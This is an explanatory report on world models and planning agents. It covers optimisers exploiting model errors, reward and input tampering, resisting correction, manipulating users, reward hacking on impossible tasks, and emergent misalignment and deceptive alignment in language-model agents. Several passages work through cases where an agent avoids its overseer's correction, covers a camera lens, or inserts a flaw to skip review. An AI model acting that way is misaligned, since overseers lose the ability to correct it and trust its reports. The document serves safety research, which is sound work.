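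The model's own predictions mostly don't reveal which plans will fail. Tian and colleagues tried to separate failing plans from successful ones by predicted cost and by how closely the predicted result resembled the training data, but neither measure did much better than chance. The search had already selected for predicted futures that look like ordinary success, so those predictions alone offer little evidence of which plans will fail.

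The same model can still be useful for ranking plans that don't come from a long search. Liu and colleagues tested a frozen world model of a simulated maze. At each of 300 moments, they used it to rank eight plans, then carried out all eight from the same starting point to check whether its top choice was the best. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The model was right 27 per cent of the time among recorded actions, 22 per cent among suggestions from a network trained on recorded behaviour, and 12 per cent among plans from a long search.

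This suggests letting a separate network propose plans and using the world model only to choose among them. This is best-of-n sampling with the world model as the scorer. In Liu and colleagues' test, choosing from 100 proposals without further search left the agent closer to its goal than the long search did at any stage they measured.

Frequent replanning also helps. On Wall, the planner reached 88 per cent success when it could observe the result of its first plan and make a second. Some of that success may be due to early stopping, because the standard procedure also ends each search after ten rounds, before the plans deteriorate. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, replanning raised success only from 64 to 70 per cent. Replanning also can't undo damage caused by the first plan, such as a warehouse robot bringing down a shelf.

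### A proof that imperfect models are exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University, shows that under fairly general conditions a model cannot be made accurate enough to rule out exploitation by an optimiser. A more accurate model still leaves the optimiser less to exploit.

The proof concerns *transition models*, which give the probability of each next state for every state and action. Let T be the transition model of the real environment and T′ that of the world model. Let J_T(π) be the total reward a policy π earns on average if the environment follows T, with later rewards counting for less. The pair T and T′ is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

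J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

The model ranks the second policy above the first, although the first is better in reality. For example, a warehouse robot might do best by going round the shelves, but a model trained on few photographs of the gap between them might rank squeezing through higher. The definition concerns rankings because an optimiser uses them to choose a policy. A model that underestimates the value of every policy by the same amount is wrong about all of them but still ranks them correctly.

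The main result is that a large enough set of available policies contains a reversed pair, unless all the policies rank in the same order in the world model as in reality, or one of the two transition models gives every policy the same value. A set is large enough if it contains some policy along with every policy that differs from it by a small change in the action probabilities. The set of all policies qualifies. So does the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best one, so restricting the search to good policies doesn't remove the problem.

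The proof is geometric. It treats policies as points on a map with two landscapes above it, one showing each policy's value in reality and the other its value in the model. If the uphill directions of the two landscapes differ at some point, a step from that point can go up in one and down in the other, and the policies on either side form a reversed pair. To avoid this, the uphill directions must match throughout the region. But each landscape is a ratio of polynomials, and such shapes are rigid enough that a match in one small region forces the two rankings to agree everywhere.

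Joar Skalse and colleagues proved a similar theorem about imperfect reward functions in 2022. The problem can be avoided there if the list of policies is finite, because under mild conditions some imperfect reward function reverses none of their rankings. The 2026 paper gives a counterexample to the corresponding guarantee for world models.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It proves that a reversed pair of policies exists, but the two might differ by only a millionth of a point, and an optimiser might never find them. The paper acknowledges this and then examines when a model has no reversals large enough to matter.

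### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

To exclude trivial reversals, the paper counts a reversal only if the gap between the two policies exceeds a tolerance, ε, both in reality and in the model. Let δ be the model's worst error, meaning the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probability it gives any event at the next step and the true probability. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let h be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that count.

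The starting point is a limit, proved by Sam Lobel and Ronald Parr in 2024, on how far the model can misjudge the value of any policy:

B = h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

For a reversal to exceed ε on both sides, the model's errors about the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. That is possible only if B is greater than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the *safe horizon*, the longest horizon at which the model is guaranteed to have no reversal larger than the tolerance:

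H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the tolerance is 1, the most reward a single step can earn, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ.

| Worst error of the model (δ) | Safe horizon in steps (ε = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 |
| 0.0001 | 101 |

Planning about ten times as far requires a model about 100 times as accurate, because a longer horizon gives the model more chances to go wrong and makes more future reward depend on each step. If a planner gave weight to all of the roughly 24,000 actions it takes to get a diamond in Minecraft, the model's worst error would have to be below two in a billion for the guarantee to hold.

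The guarantee covers the worst case, and real systems may do much better. The paper gives two examples of exploitable pairs with a horizon of 10. In one, the largest reversal was 4.35 points, against a limit of 8.52. In the other, it was 0.66 against 8.79. The results assume a finite number of states and actions, so they don't directly cover a robot arm that can move by any distance.

The bigger practical difficulty is δ, which is the model's worst error in any situation, not its average error. A model that is certain of the wrong outcome in a single situation has a δ of 1 and a safe horizon of two steps. Nobody can measure δ for a robot with a camera, because that would require knowing the true probabilities in every situation. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how quickly the accuracy required of a model grows with the horizon than for certifying a particular system.

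### What the standard remedies cost

Most remedies are meant to keep the optimiser where the model is reliable, which requires a way to identify those regions. The usual method is to train an *ensemble*, several world models with different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are thin. Training and running several models takes little computation for a network like Ha and Schmidhuber's, but a great deal for a video generator.

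Members of an ensemble can also make the same mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that models that score outputs may share the errors that optimisation reaches, even when their seeds differ. Something similar probably happened on Wall. When Tian and colleagues penalised plans on which five predictors disagreed, success rose from 39 to 61 per cent, compared with 82 per cent when they corrected the data. If all five had learned from the same faulty positions, their disagreement would have been little help in detecting that fault.

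Another approach is to keep rollouts short, so that errors have little time to compound. In 2019 Michael Janner and colleagues introduced *model-based policy optimisation* (MBPO), which starts each rollout from a state recorded in the real environment and stops it after a few steps. Like Dreamer 4, however, MBPO relies on a learned estimate of the reward beyond the end of the rollout, and that estimate can be wrong too. MBPO also needs real recordings of the situations that matter.

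MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020, allows the policy to visit unfamiliar places but reduces the reward for doing so. It replaces the reward r with

r − λu,

where u is an estimate of the model's uncertainty, usually from an ensemble, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that the warehouse planner predicts 2 points for a familiar aisle, with an uncertainty of 0.2, and 3 points for the gap between the shelves, with an uncertainty of 2. With λ = 1, the aisle wins by 1.8 to 1. With λ = 0.1, the gap wins by 2.8 to 1.98.

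A penalty on uncertainty discourages good shortcuts that nobody has recorded as well as bad ones, so engineers have to decide how much performance to give up. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports this trade-off for a model of a four-legged robot. Without a penalty, the policy earned more reward in the model but spent more time in states where the model was uncertain. Larger penalties narrowed the gap between the policy's performance in the model and in a separate simulation, but also lowered the reward it earned in the model.

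MOReL, introduced by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues in 2020, sets a threshold for disagreement between the models. If they disagree by more than this, the rollout enters a low-reward halt state and never leaves it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* credits this method with strong guarantees about the quality of the resulting policy. But the policy learns to avoid whatever the recordings don't cover. A robot trained this way might always take the long way round the warehouse, which is usually worth it when the alternative is an untested route past people.

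Tian and colleagues propose a check that takes less computation and needs only one world model. They trained a small network to infer the total movement between two successive predicted states. The planner then penalises a plan for any mismatch between this estimate and the movement in the plan. This raised success on Wall to 76 per cent, and it added at most 3.1 per cent to planning time on the tasks where they measured it. But the check suits tasks in which movements add up. It can also lower success where there was little exploitation to begin with. In one such case, success fell from 67 to 52 per cent.

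### Do the remedies work for large video and language models?

There is reasonable evidence that short rollouts and fresh data help with video models. Jiang and colleagues trained policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Their simulator was a video generator from the Wan2.2 family, which also produced the imaginary milk-carton lift. They started many rollouts near critical moments, especially those where the current policy failed, so the model had fewer steps to predict before reaching them. After a first round of training, they collected more runs with the improved policy and used them to update the video model.

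Jiang and colleagues tested their method on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and allowed every method 2,500 runs per group of tasks. A policy trained on one demonstration per task succeeded 40.5 per cent of the time. Further training on these runs without a world model raised this to 44.6 per cent. An earlier method that used a video model as an ordinary simulator reached 50.9 per cent, but did not improve success on the longest tasks. Their method reached 69.5 per cent and raised success on the longest tasks from 13.8 to 35.8 per cent. In 30 trials of each task, average success rose from 51 to 80 per cent on one physical robot and from 16 to 29 per cent on another.

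These are large gains, and they show that a policy can learn something useful in a model with known faults. However, the method also includes changes to the video generator, so the headline comparison doesn't show how much the shorter rollouts contributed. All the physical tasks took place on a tabletop. Jiang and colleagues expect errors to accumulate more in longer tasks and with robots that move around, and they offer no formal limit on how far a hallucination can mislead the policy. (A *hallucination* here is a predicted outcome that looks plausible but doesn't match what really happens.)

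To collect data that included failures, Yin and colleagues let a robot arm play with objects for up to eight hours at a time, with almost no supervision. A model trained on six hours of this play predicted missed grasps and collisions more accurately than one trained on six hours of human demonstrations. Training a policy inside the play-trained model raised the policy's real-world success rate by up to 65 per cent. The approach requires a robot that can fail safely, and Yin and colleagues kept the arm's movements within conservative limits, so data about dangerous failures will probably remain scarce.

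Pessimism has worked less well with video models. *HaWMPO* (2026) adapts the idea behind MOPO by reducing the influence of badly hallucinated stretches of video on training. But *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) shows why making a model less optimistic may not be enough. When researchers trained a robot world model on fresh examples of failure, its optimism fell by 12.4 percentage points, but it also gave lower values to actions that actually succeeded. A planner needs good actions to score higher than bad ones, and lowering every score doesn't help with that. The paper's fix, CureWM, separated the two better, but using it to pick the best of several candidate actions brought no statistically established benefit.

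There is even less evidence about language models used as simulators. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that they can invent plausible but incorrect results, which a policy then learns to exploit. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that the Qwen Team's simulator works well only with a sufficiently detailed description of the starting state. Without one, the simulation is less faithful and the benefits of training shrink. The team also trained search agents in entirely fictional worlds, so that they could not mistake invented facts for real ones, and reports that the skills carried over to real searches. However, a policy trained this way can still learn tricks that work only in the simulator.

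Ensembles are also hard to apply to text, because two simulators may describe the same result in different words or make the same mistake in similar words. Developers can check a simulator more directly by comparing its output with that of the real program. *EnvSimBench* (2026) does this for language models that simulate software environments, and warns that agents trained in hallucinated environments are optimising a corrupted reward. But the comparison requires a working version of the environment, and developers most want a simulator when no working version is available.

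## What happens when the model is accurate but the objective is wrong?

A better world model improves a planner's predictions but does not change its objective. A planner with a perfect model can find the plan that actually scores best, but people may hate that plan if the score is a poor measure of what they want. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score on such an imperfect measure in a way the designers did not intend. Wang and colleagues therefore treat evaluation and prediction as separate stages when they classify how a combined system can fail.

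An accurate model can make a bad objective more dangerous. With a crude model, a planner misses many of the plans that would score well without doing what the designers intended, because the model doesn't predict that they would work. If the planner exploits a crude model's errors, the real score falls short of the predicted one, which can alert developers to the problem. When only the objective is wrong, the two scores match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the fault.

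Objectives that a system learns from people's feedback have the same weakness. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Google DeepMind safety researcher Dragan gives the example of persuasion. A little persuasion helps a tutor, so people approve of it in training, but they never see a lot of it there. The learned score may then keep rising with more persuasion, without limit. A weak planner never reaches the levels of persuasion where this matters, but a strong one may.

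### A camera that shows the wrong thing

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate. A predictor takes a camera's recording so far and a possible sequence of actions, and returns the video the camera would record next. People rate some of these videos, and another network learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then looks for the actions whose video has the highest predicted rating.

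Raters can follow a plan that only locks a door, but they have to judge a plan with thousands of small steps by the video. The video shows a diamond on its pedestal whether the diamond is safe, a thief has swapped it for a fake, or the plan has put a picture of a diamond in front of the lens, so all these plans earn the same rating. If protecting the diamond is difficult and faking the picture is easy, the search will mostly find plans that fake the picture.

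The predictor can be entirely accurate. To predict the video correctly after somebody tampers with the camera, it has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues want to train such models to report the information in their calculations, but the planner does not use that information as long as its objective depends only on the video.

The warehouse robot has the same problem, because its objective counts tiles in a predicted photograph. Suppose engineers give the robot an arm and a longer planning horizon. A pallet blocks the crate from the loading bay, and a printed photograph of a correctly delivered crate hangs on the wall. A predicted photograph with no crate in it scores 0.

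| Plan | Score with a crude model | Score with an accurate model | Crate's real distance from the bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the crate down beside the pallet | 2 | 2 | 1 tile |
| Drive into the pallet | 3 | 1 | 2 tiles |
| Hold the printed photograph over the lens | 0 | 3 | 2 tiles |

The crude model predicts that the crate will pass straight through the pallet, so the planner drives into it. The next real photograph scores 1 instead of the predicted 3, and the staff learn that the model needs better data. The accurate model correctly predicts both the collision and what the camera will record with the print in front of it, so the planner covers the lens and the real score is 3, as predicted.

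A second camera would probably defeat this trick. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors, but they doubt that these would be enough against a system capable of very sophisticated plans. They also think it a bad sign if people have to keep adding cameras to protect a diamond from their own security system. The vault example is deliberately exaggerated, and a robot can find such a plan only if its actions allow it and its search reaches it. But the problem can arise without malice or an inaccurate model, and a longer search makes it worse.

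### Tampering with the objective

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) classifies the covered lens as *input tampering*, in which a system corrupts the information its reward function receives. In *reward function tampering*, the system changes the function itself, or the feedback that trains it. Under the paper's definition, a system has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would raise its reward.

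They illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step the reward is

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want the agent to collect diamonds and avoid rocks, so a, the reward for each diamond, should be 1 and b, the reward for each rock, should be −1. They mistakenly give the agent a function that rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the tile where the user stands, the user corrects both numbers. Two other tiles let the agent flip the signs of a and b itself. An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive sets both numbers to 1 and collects diamonds and rocks alike.

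Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to a 2007 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent predicts future states with its world model but scores them with its current reward function. If Sₜ is the predicted state at time t, Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time, and k is the present, the agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Rewriting the reward function no longer raises the agent's score, because the agent calculates that score with the current function.

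A more complete picture of its own future can make an agent resist correction. Suppose the agent foresees that it will stop collecting rocks once the user corrects it. That would be a loss by its present objective, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though it will always act on its present objective, it has no reason to avoid the user or seek the user out. In the grid, that agent accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

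Another design treats the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed objective that the agent cannot influence. In the grid, this agent visits the user as soon as it can. But its designers must specify how corrections relate to what the user wants, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It might also value information so highly that it interrogates the user by force.

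These results apply to idealised agents and assume, for example, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if other people can inspect the function, because an agent might then alter it to persuade them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also leave open how to write a good reward function. In the 2021 revision of their paper, they judged that most agents of the time could not tamper seriously, but that judgement predates the language-model agents of 2026.

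Scoring futures by the present objective doesn't stop the agent from covering the lens either, since that objective also gives the fake picture 3 points. To address input tampering, Everitt and colleagues develop Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to score the model's belief about the world instead of the picture. If the latent state records that the crate is still on the floor, the fake picture earns little. However, training on pictures favours tracking the real crate only if some later picture depends on where it is, for instance because the print might fall.

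The reward function must also interpret the latent state correctly, even after retraining has changed how the model encodes it. One version of a model might represent 90 per cent confidence that a crate is delivered as (0.9, 0.1), and the next as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. V-JEPA 2's planner already scores latent states, but it derives the goal state from a photograph, so a convincing fake of the goal could probably still score well.

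### LeCun's case for safety by design

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an architecture in which the objective is a separate and permanent part of the machine. His slides *World Models*, from a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, present the architecture as a long-term vision for AI and describe AMI Labs' systems as "controllable and safe".

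In this design, a cost module evaluates the outcomes that the world model predicts. Its fixed part, the *intrinsic cost*, measures the discomfort of a present or predicted state as a single number. For a robot, discomfort might include overheating, a low battery or a nearby person in pain. A *trainable critic* learns to estimate future intrinsic cost. The planner searches for the actions with the lowest total cost, and a configurator can adjust the costs to suit the task. The 2022 paper specifies that the intrinsic cost itself must be immutable, to prevent the machine's behaviour from drifting.

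The slides add guardrail costs along the predicted sequence. If C is the task cost, G is the guardrail cost and s₁ to s₃ are three predicted states, a three-step planner minimises

C(s₃) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + G(s₃).

LeCun applies the same scheme at several levels of detail. In his example, a high-level plan to travel from New York to Paris sets smaller goals, such as reaching the airport, and a lower level works out how to hail a taxi. Each level has its own guardrails.

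There are good reasons to build safety into a planner through guardrails. Fine-tuning makes a language model tend to behave well, but an unusual request may fall outside the examples it was trained on. A planner can check every plan against its guardrails, even in situations that its trainers didn't foresee. Engineers can change a guardrail and see the effect in the next plan without retraining. They can also examine the predicted outcome that led to a choice, as far as they can read the latent states.

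An agent with a fixed intrinsic cost also cannot rewrite its own reward. LeCun recommends planning instead of reinforcement learning, which he would use only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan does not turn out as predicted. This would leave fewer opportunities for training to instil a goal that nobody chose.

A guardrail's effect depends on whether it is a constraint the planner must satisfy or a cost it can trade against other gains. Suppose the warehouse planner loses half a point for touching the camera. Covering the lens then scores 2.5, which still beats the honest plan's 2. Raising the penalty to 10 points prevents this for a single delivery. But if the penalty applies only once and covering the lens gains one point on every delivery, a planner that looks more than ten deliveries ahead will still cover it. A constraint against touching the camera removes this trade,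 but it still allows the planner to block the view by tipping a shelf in front of the camera.

A guardrail can reject only harm that the model predicts and the rule recognises. The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) notes that world models can improve safety by blocking actions predicted to have risky outcomes, but they become a new target for attackers once people trust them to check safety.

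### What would the intrinsic cost contain?

Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher, accepts that LeCun's architecture might lead to controllable AI. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that nobody yet knows how to write the intrinsic cost this requires. It must give good reason to expect the machine to have the intended motives, while leaving it capable of work such as human-level scientific research.

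LeCun's paper suggests hunger, pain and curiosity as possible drives. Byrnes replies that all three would give a capable planner reasons to escape human control. If a low battery counts as hunger, and the model predicts that people may decide not to recharge it, the planner does better by securing its own electricity. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping its goal unchanged help an agent achieve almost any goal. Byrnes argues that leaving out those three drives wouldn't solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for learning and even a desire to design better solar cells creates the same incentives.

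The paper also mentions social drives, such as enjoying human company and praise and disliking human pain. Byrnes tries to work out how an engineer might build them. People could watch video from a robot's camera and rate from 1 to 10 how much company, joy, praise or pain each frame shows. A network could learn to predict the ratings, and engineers could then freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. But if the robot strapped people to beds and gave them so much heroin that they kept thanking it, the frames would show company, joy and praise with no pain, so they might get nearly perfect ratings.

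The network might instead score such frames unpredictably, because they are unlike anything in its training data. The critic can similarly misjudge unfamiliar plans. In both cases, a search for low costs will tend to find the mistakes, much as a planner finds the errors in a world model. Freezing the cost prevents it from drifting but also preserves any existing mistakes.

Byrnes admits that he is guessing at what LeCun had in mind, and his example shows only that one way of building social drives fails. He also thinks a solution is possible in principle, since most human brains already have one. But the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that the architecture will be safe, and suggesting a few drives doesn't meet it.

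LeCun has publicly offered two partial replies. In an article for Scientific American, he and a co-author argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a desire to dominate. This is a good answer to people who expect machines to have an innate desire for power, but it doesn't address instrumental convergence, where a planner seeks control only because control helps it achieve its objective. LeCun has also compared AI with turbojets, which engineers made reliable through continual refinement rather than by solving one safety problem in advance.

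The turbojet comparison works well for the uses AMI Labs puts first, such as industrial process control. Engineers know how to set limits on temperature and pressure, and can refine them over time. The comparison is weaker for a general-purpose agent, because refinement requires people to notice failures and survive them. Unlike a turbojet, such an agent could also plan around its inspections. LeCun's slides show where the guardrails enter the calculation but not what they should be, so Byrnes's objection still stands.

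### When the environment is people

Some planners have people as their environment. A recommender system chooses what to show its users, often to increase clicks or viewing time. If it plans ahead, the users' tastes are part of the state its actions can change, and some tastes are easier to satisfy than others.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a network on records of what users had seen and chosen. The network is in effect a world model of the users. It estimates a user's current preferences and predicts their next choice, and its rollouts predict how those preferences would change under an unreleased recommender.

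They tested it on simulated users, whose preferences changed according to a model from earlier research. The network predicted these changes almost as well as a method that knew the true rules. A recommender that learned to maximise long-term engagement pushed the users' preferences towards a single point, and one that looked only one step ahead did so less.

The team also designed a measure of unwanted influence, which compares the changes in users' preferences with "safe shifts", such as those that random recommendations would produce. On this measure, the long-term recommender did 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40 per cent worse than a recommender penalised for manipulation. A model of people can therefore help to detect manipulation as well as carry it out. But these users were simulated, and the team noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation recommenders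 cause in practice.

The right objective is also hard to define. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates them at first and rates the experience −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives +100 each time he sees more. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so if a system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them and looks at least three steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him.

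Carroll and colleagues analyse a simplified setting in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the original set after a change. They prove that a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change if the average long-run rating afterwards is higher than any policy could achieve without it. A short horizon is not always safer. Clickbait gets attention at once and loses trust later, so a short-sighted system may choose it where a far-sighted one would not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

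Another option is to judge everything by Bob's initial preferences, an approach they associate with Everitt and colleagues. This protects Bob if he starts out with no taste for conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and if he changes his mind, it will try to reverse the change.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or rules out too much. Their most cautious proposal permits a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

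### From a wrong objective to a catastrophe

Dragan uses a hypothetical AI that writes software to describe how a wrong objective could lead to a catastrophe. Its trainers reward it when reviewers approve and deploy its code changes, so it learns to get changes deployed, whether or not they are good. Later the developers use it for AI research and stop checking every change. Its best plan for getting changes deployed is now to insert a security flaw that lets it skip review from then on.

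Several things have to be true before such a plan leads to disaster, and the evidence for them varies.

| Link in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The objective differs from what people want | Good: Dragan cites an experiment in which training on human feedback raised people's ratings while true performance fell |
| The system pursues the objective competently in new situations | Partial: Dragan regards this as a crux, and thinks planning would make it more likely |
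| The horizon extends beyond the point where people would correct the system | Depends on the design: Carroll and colleagues show in theory how a long horizon can make influence worthwhile |
| The world model covers the people who oversee the system | Indirect: the 2022 recommender experiment modelled simulated users, not overseers |
| The best-scoring plan avoids correction | Formal: Everitt and colleagues show it for idealised agents and a small grid |
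| The plan defeats real safeguards and does irreversible harm | Hypothetical in all these works |

How far ahead the warehouse robot plans can determine whether it blocks a correction to its objective. Suppose faked photographs earn it one point a day. The staff will discover the fakes after two days and correct the objective, after which the robot will earn nothing by its present objective. If it blocks the correction, it will lose 5 points in missed work. Over h days, accepting correction earns 2 points and blocking it earns h − 5, so blocking earns more if the horizon is longer than seven days. Over 30 days, blocking earns 25 points, compared with 2 for accepting correction. The robot can make this calculation only if it can predict what the staff will do, so a better model of the overseers matters.

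Dragan agrees with the common objection that a system clever enough to carry out such a plan would probably know that nobody wanted it. Her concern is that knowing what people want doesn't make it the system's objective. This knowledge is also what makes deception useful. A system that sincerely believed people wanted endless code changes would have no reason to hide them, so its developers would have many chances to correct it.

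The natural remedy is to use the model's understanding of what people want as the objective. Dragan considers this promising, but found the models available in 2024 too inconsistent. When she asked for an explanation, one model rejected a proposal to make people falsely believe they were happy, but it accepted the same proposal when she asked only for a yes or no.

Good behaviour in training doesn't show that a system has the right goal. A system with the wrong goal might behave well only to avoid shutdown, a possibility that *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) considers. Similarly, a mesa-optimiser might predict well only to survive. This makes dangerous systems hard to recognise, but it doesn't show that training often produces them.

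LeCun's design could use a guardrail to block plans that interfere with correction. Engineers would then have to define interference well enough to cover any form of it that a capable planner might find, which is another version of the problem Byrnes describes.

### Do world models favour deception?

*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) argues that agents with world models are more capable of reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and deceptive alignment, because they can simulate the consequences of their actions. *Goal misgeneralisation* is learning the wrong goal from correct feedback. *Deceptive alignment* is behaving well under supervision in order to pursue a different goal later.

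The argument is sound for reward hacking, as the example of the printed photograph in the warehouse suggests. It is less convincing for goal misgeneralisation, because a world model may help an agent pursue a wrong goal, but its presence does not explain why training produced that goal. For deception, the argument concerns the agent's ability. An agent that can predict how an overseer will react is better able both to mislead that person and to explain things clearly, and its objective largely determines which it does.

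Parmar's experiments address a different risk, that an attacker's small change to an input may persist through a rollout. The amplification factor was 2.26 in one small model and 0.65 in another. These results may matter for security, but they don't show whether world models make agents more deceptive.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguishes deception that serves a planner's goals from false statements that result from an inaccurate world model. A more accurate world model should make such errors rarer, even if it makes deliberate deception more effective.

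Agents can also learn to mislead people without planning to. In another of Dragan's hypothetical examples, a user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and an AI hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation. The user sees only a successful booking and approves, so training reinforces the hacking. Researchers could test Parmar's claim by giving two similarly skilled agents the same flawed objective, but only one of them a world model, and comparing how often each misleads its overseers when doing so raises its score.

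## What do language-model agents show about adding optimisation to a simulator?

Language-model agents are the most widely used systems in which one network both makes predictions and chooses actions. An agent that writes software or browses the web usually starts as a text predictor, and its developers then use reinforcement learning to train the same weights to complete tasks. These agents are an imperfect test case for other combined systems because a language model usually picks its next words directly, whereas V-JEPA 2's planner scores hundreds of rollouts before it acts. If a language model predicts where an action will lead, it does so inside its weights or in the reasoning it writes out beforehand.

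### What each stage of training rewards

*Pre-training* rewards only accurate prediction, whether the next token belongs to a line from a medical textbook or a murderer's speech in a novel.

Everything after that is *post-training*. Developers lay out text as a dialogue between a user and an AI character, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls the Assistant. They adjust the weights so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. To make an agent, they also give the model tasks, score each attempt, and make high-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt at a coding task might earn one point if the program passes its tests, in which case a program that switches the tests off would earn the same point as a correct one.

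Reinforcement learning removes the protection on which Janus's case for predictors relied, because it works by sampling the network's outputs and rewarding their results.

How much this changes the network depends partly on β, the weight of the penalty for straying from the original model. The ideal policy multiplies the original probability of an output with reward r by e^(r/β), much as Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by how well it predicts the evidence. A lightly trained model therefore resembles a predictor conditioned on having scored well. If β is very small, the original probabilities hardly matter, and the model is easier to understand as an optimiser.

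Suppose a task has no honest solution, and the original model would cheat on one attempt in 100,000. Cheating earns one point and anything else earns nothing. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy cheats on 18 per cent of attempts, and with β = 0.05 it cheats on more than 99.9 per cent. If honest solutions existed and also earned one point, the policy would favour them over cheating by the same ratio as the original model did. Impossible tasks are therefore especially likely to teach cheating, and developers often set them by accident.

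### The case for a character

Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, argue that post-training leaves the network largely a simulator playing a character. Pre-training teaches it to imitate many people, fictional characters and machines. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and fills in its personality. On this view, the agent's goals belong to this simulated character, not to the network. Marks and his co-authors suggest predicting the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give the reply it contains.

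This question helps to explain a result that surprised many researchers. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the Assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and some of those answers favoured enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 6 per cent of the time.

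A control experiment trained a model on examples in which the Assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. This model showed almost no broader misalignment.

Bayes' rule suggests why the request matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network initially assigns a 98 per cent probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer, 1.9 per cent to its being careless and 0.1 per cent to its being malicious. A careful programmer leaves an unrequested security hole 1 per cent of the time, a careless one 20 per cent, and a malicious one 90 per cent. After one example of an unrequested hole, the careful programmer is still the most likely, at 68 per cent. After five, the malicious one is at 99 per cent. But if the user asked for the hole, all three would supply it equally often, and the probabilities would not change.

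This explanation fits the results only loosely. After 6,000 examples, a predictor that updated this way would assign virtually all probability to the Assistant being malicious, but the real model answered normally most of the time. A malicious character that often behaves normally could explain this, but Marks and colleagues also think it is too strong to describe fine-tuning as only conditioning.

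Evidence from inside the networks supports this theory. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger when fine-tuning made the model misaligned. Directly strengthening or weakening the pattern made the misbehaviour more or less common. In ordinary text, the pattern is also active in quotations from morally questionable characters, so the fine-tuning apparently drew on something the network had learned in pre-training. However, Marks and colleagues warn that reused patterns may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for their theory look stronger than it is.

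In another example, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a few words about a secret goal and let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. This would be hard to explain by reward, because its post-training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, but they are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI.

### The case for goals learned from reward

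Reinforcement learning can produce an agent without starting from an existing character. For example, networks with random initial weights have learned to play superhuman chess and Go from wins and losses alone. Marks and colleagues accept this, but argue that post-training will usually reuse the characters a language model already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. They expect this argument to weaken if developers scale up reinforcement learning enormously or train agents for work unlike anything people do. They did not notice their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they say this is only an impression.

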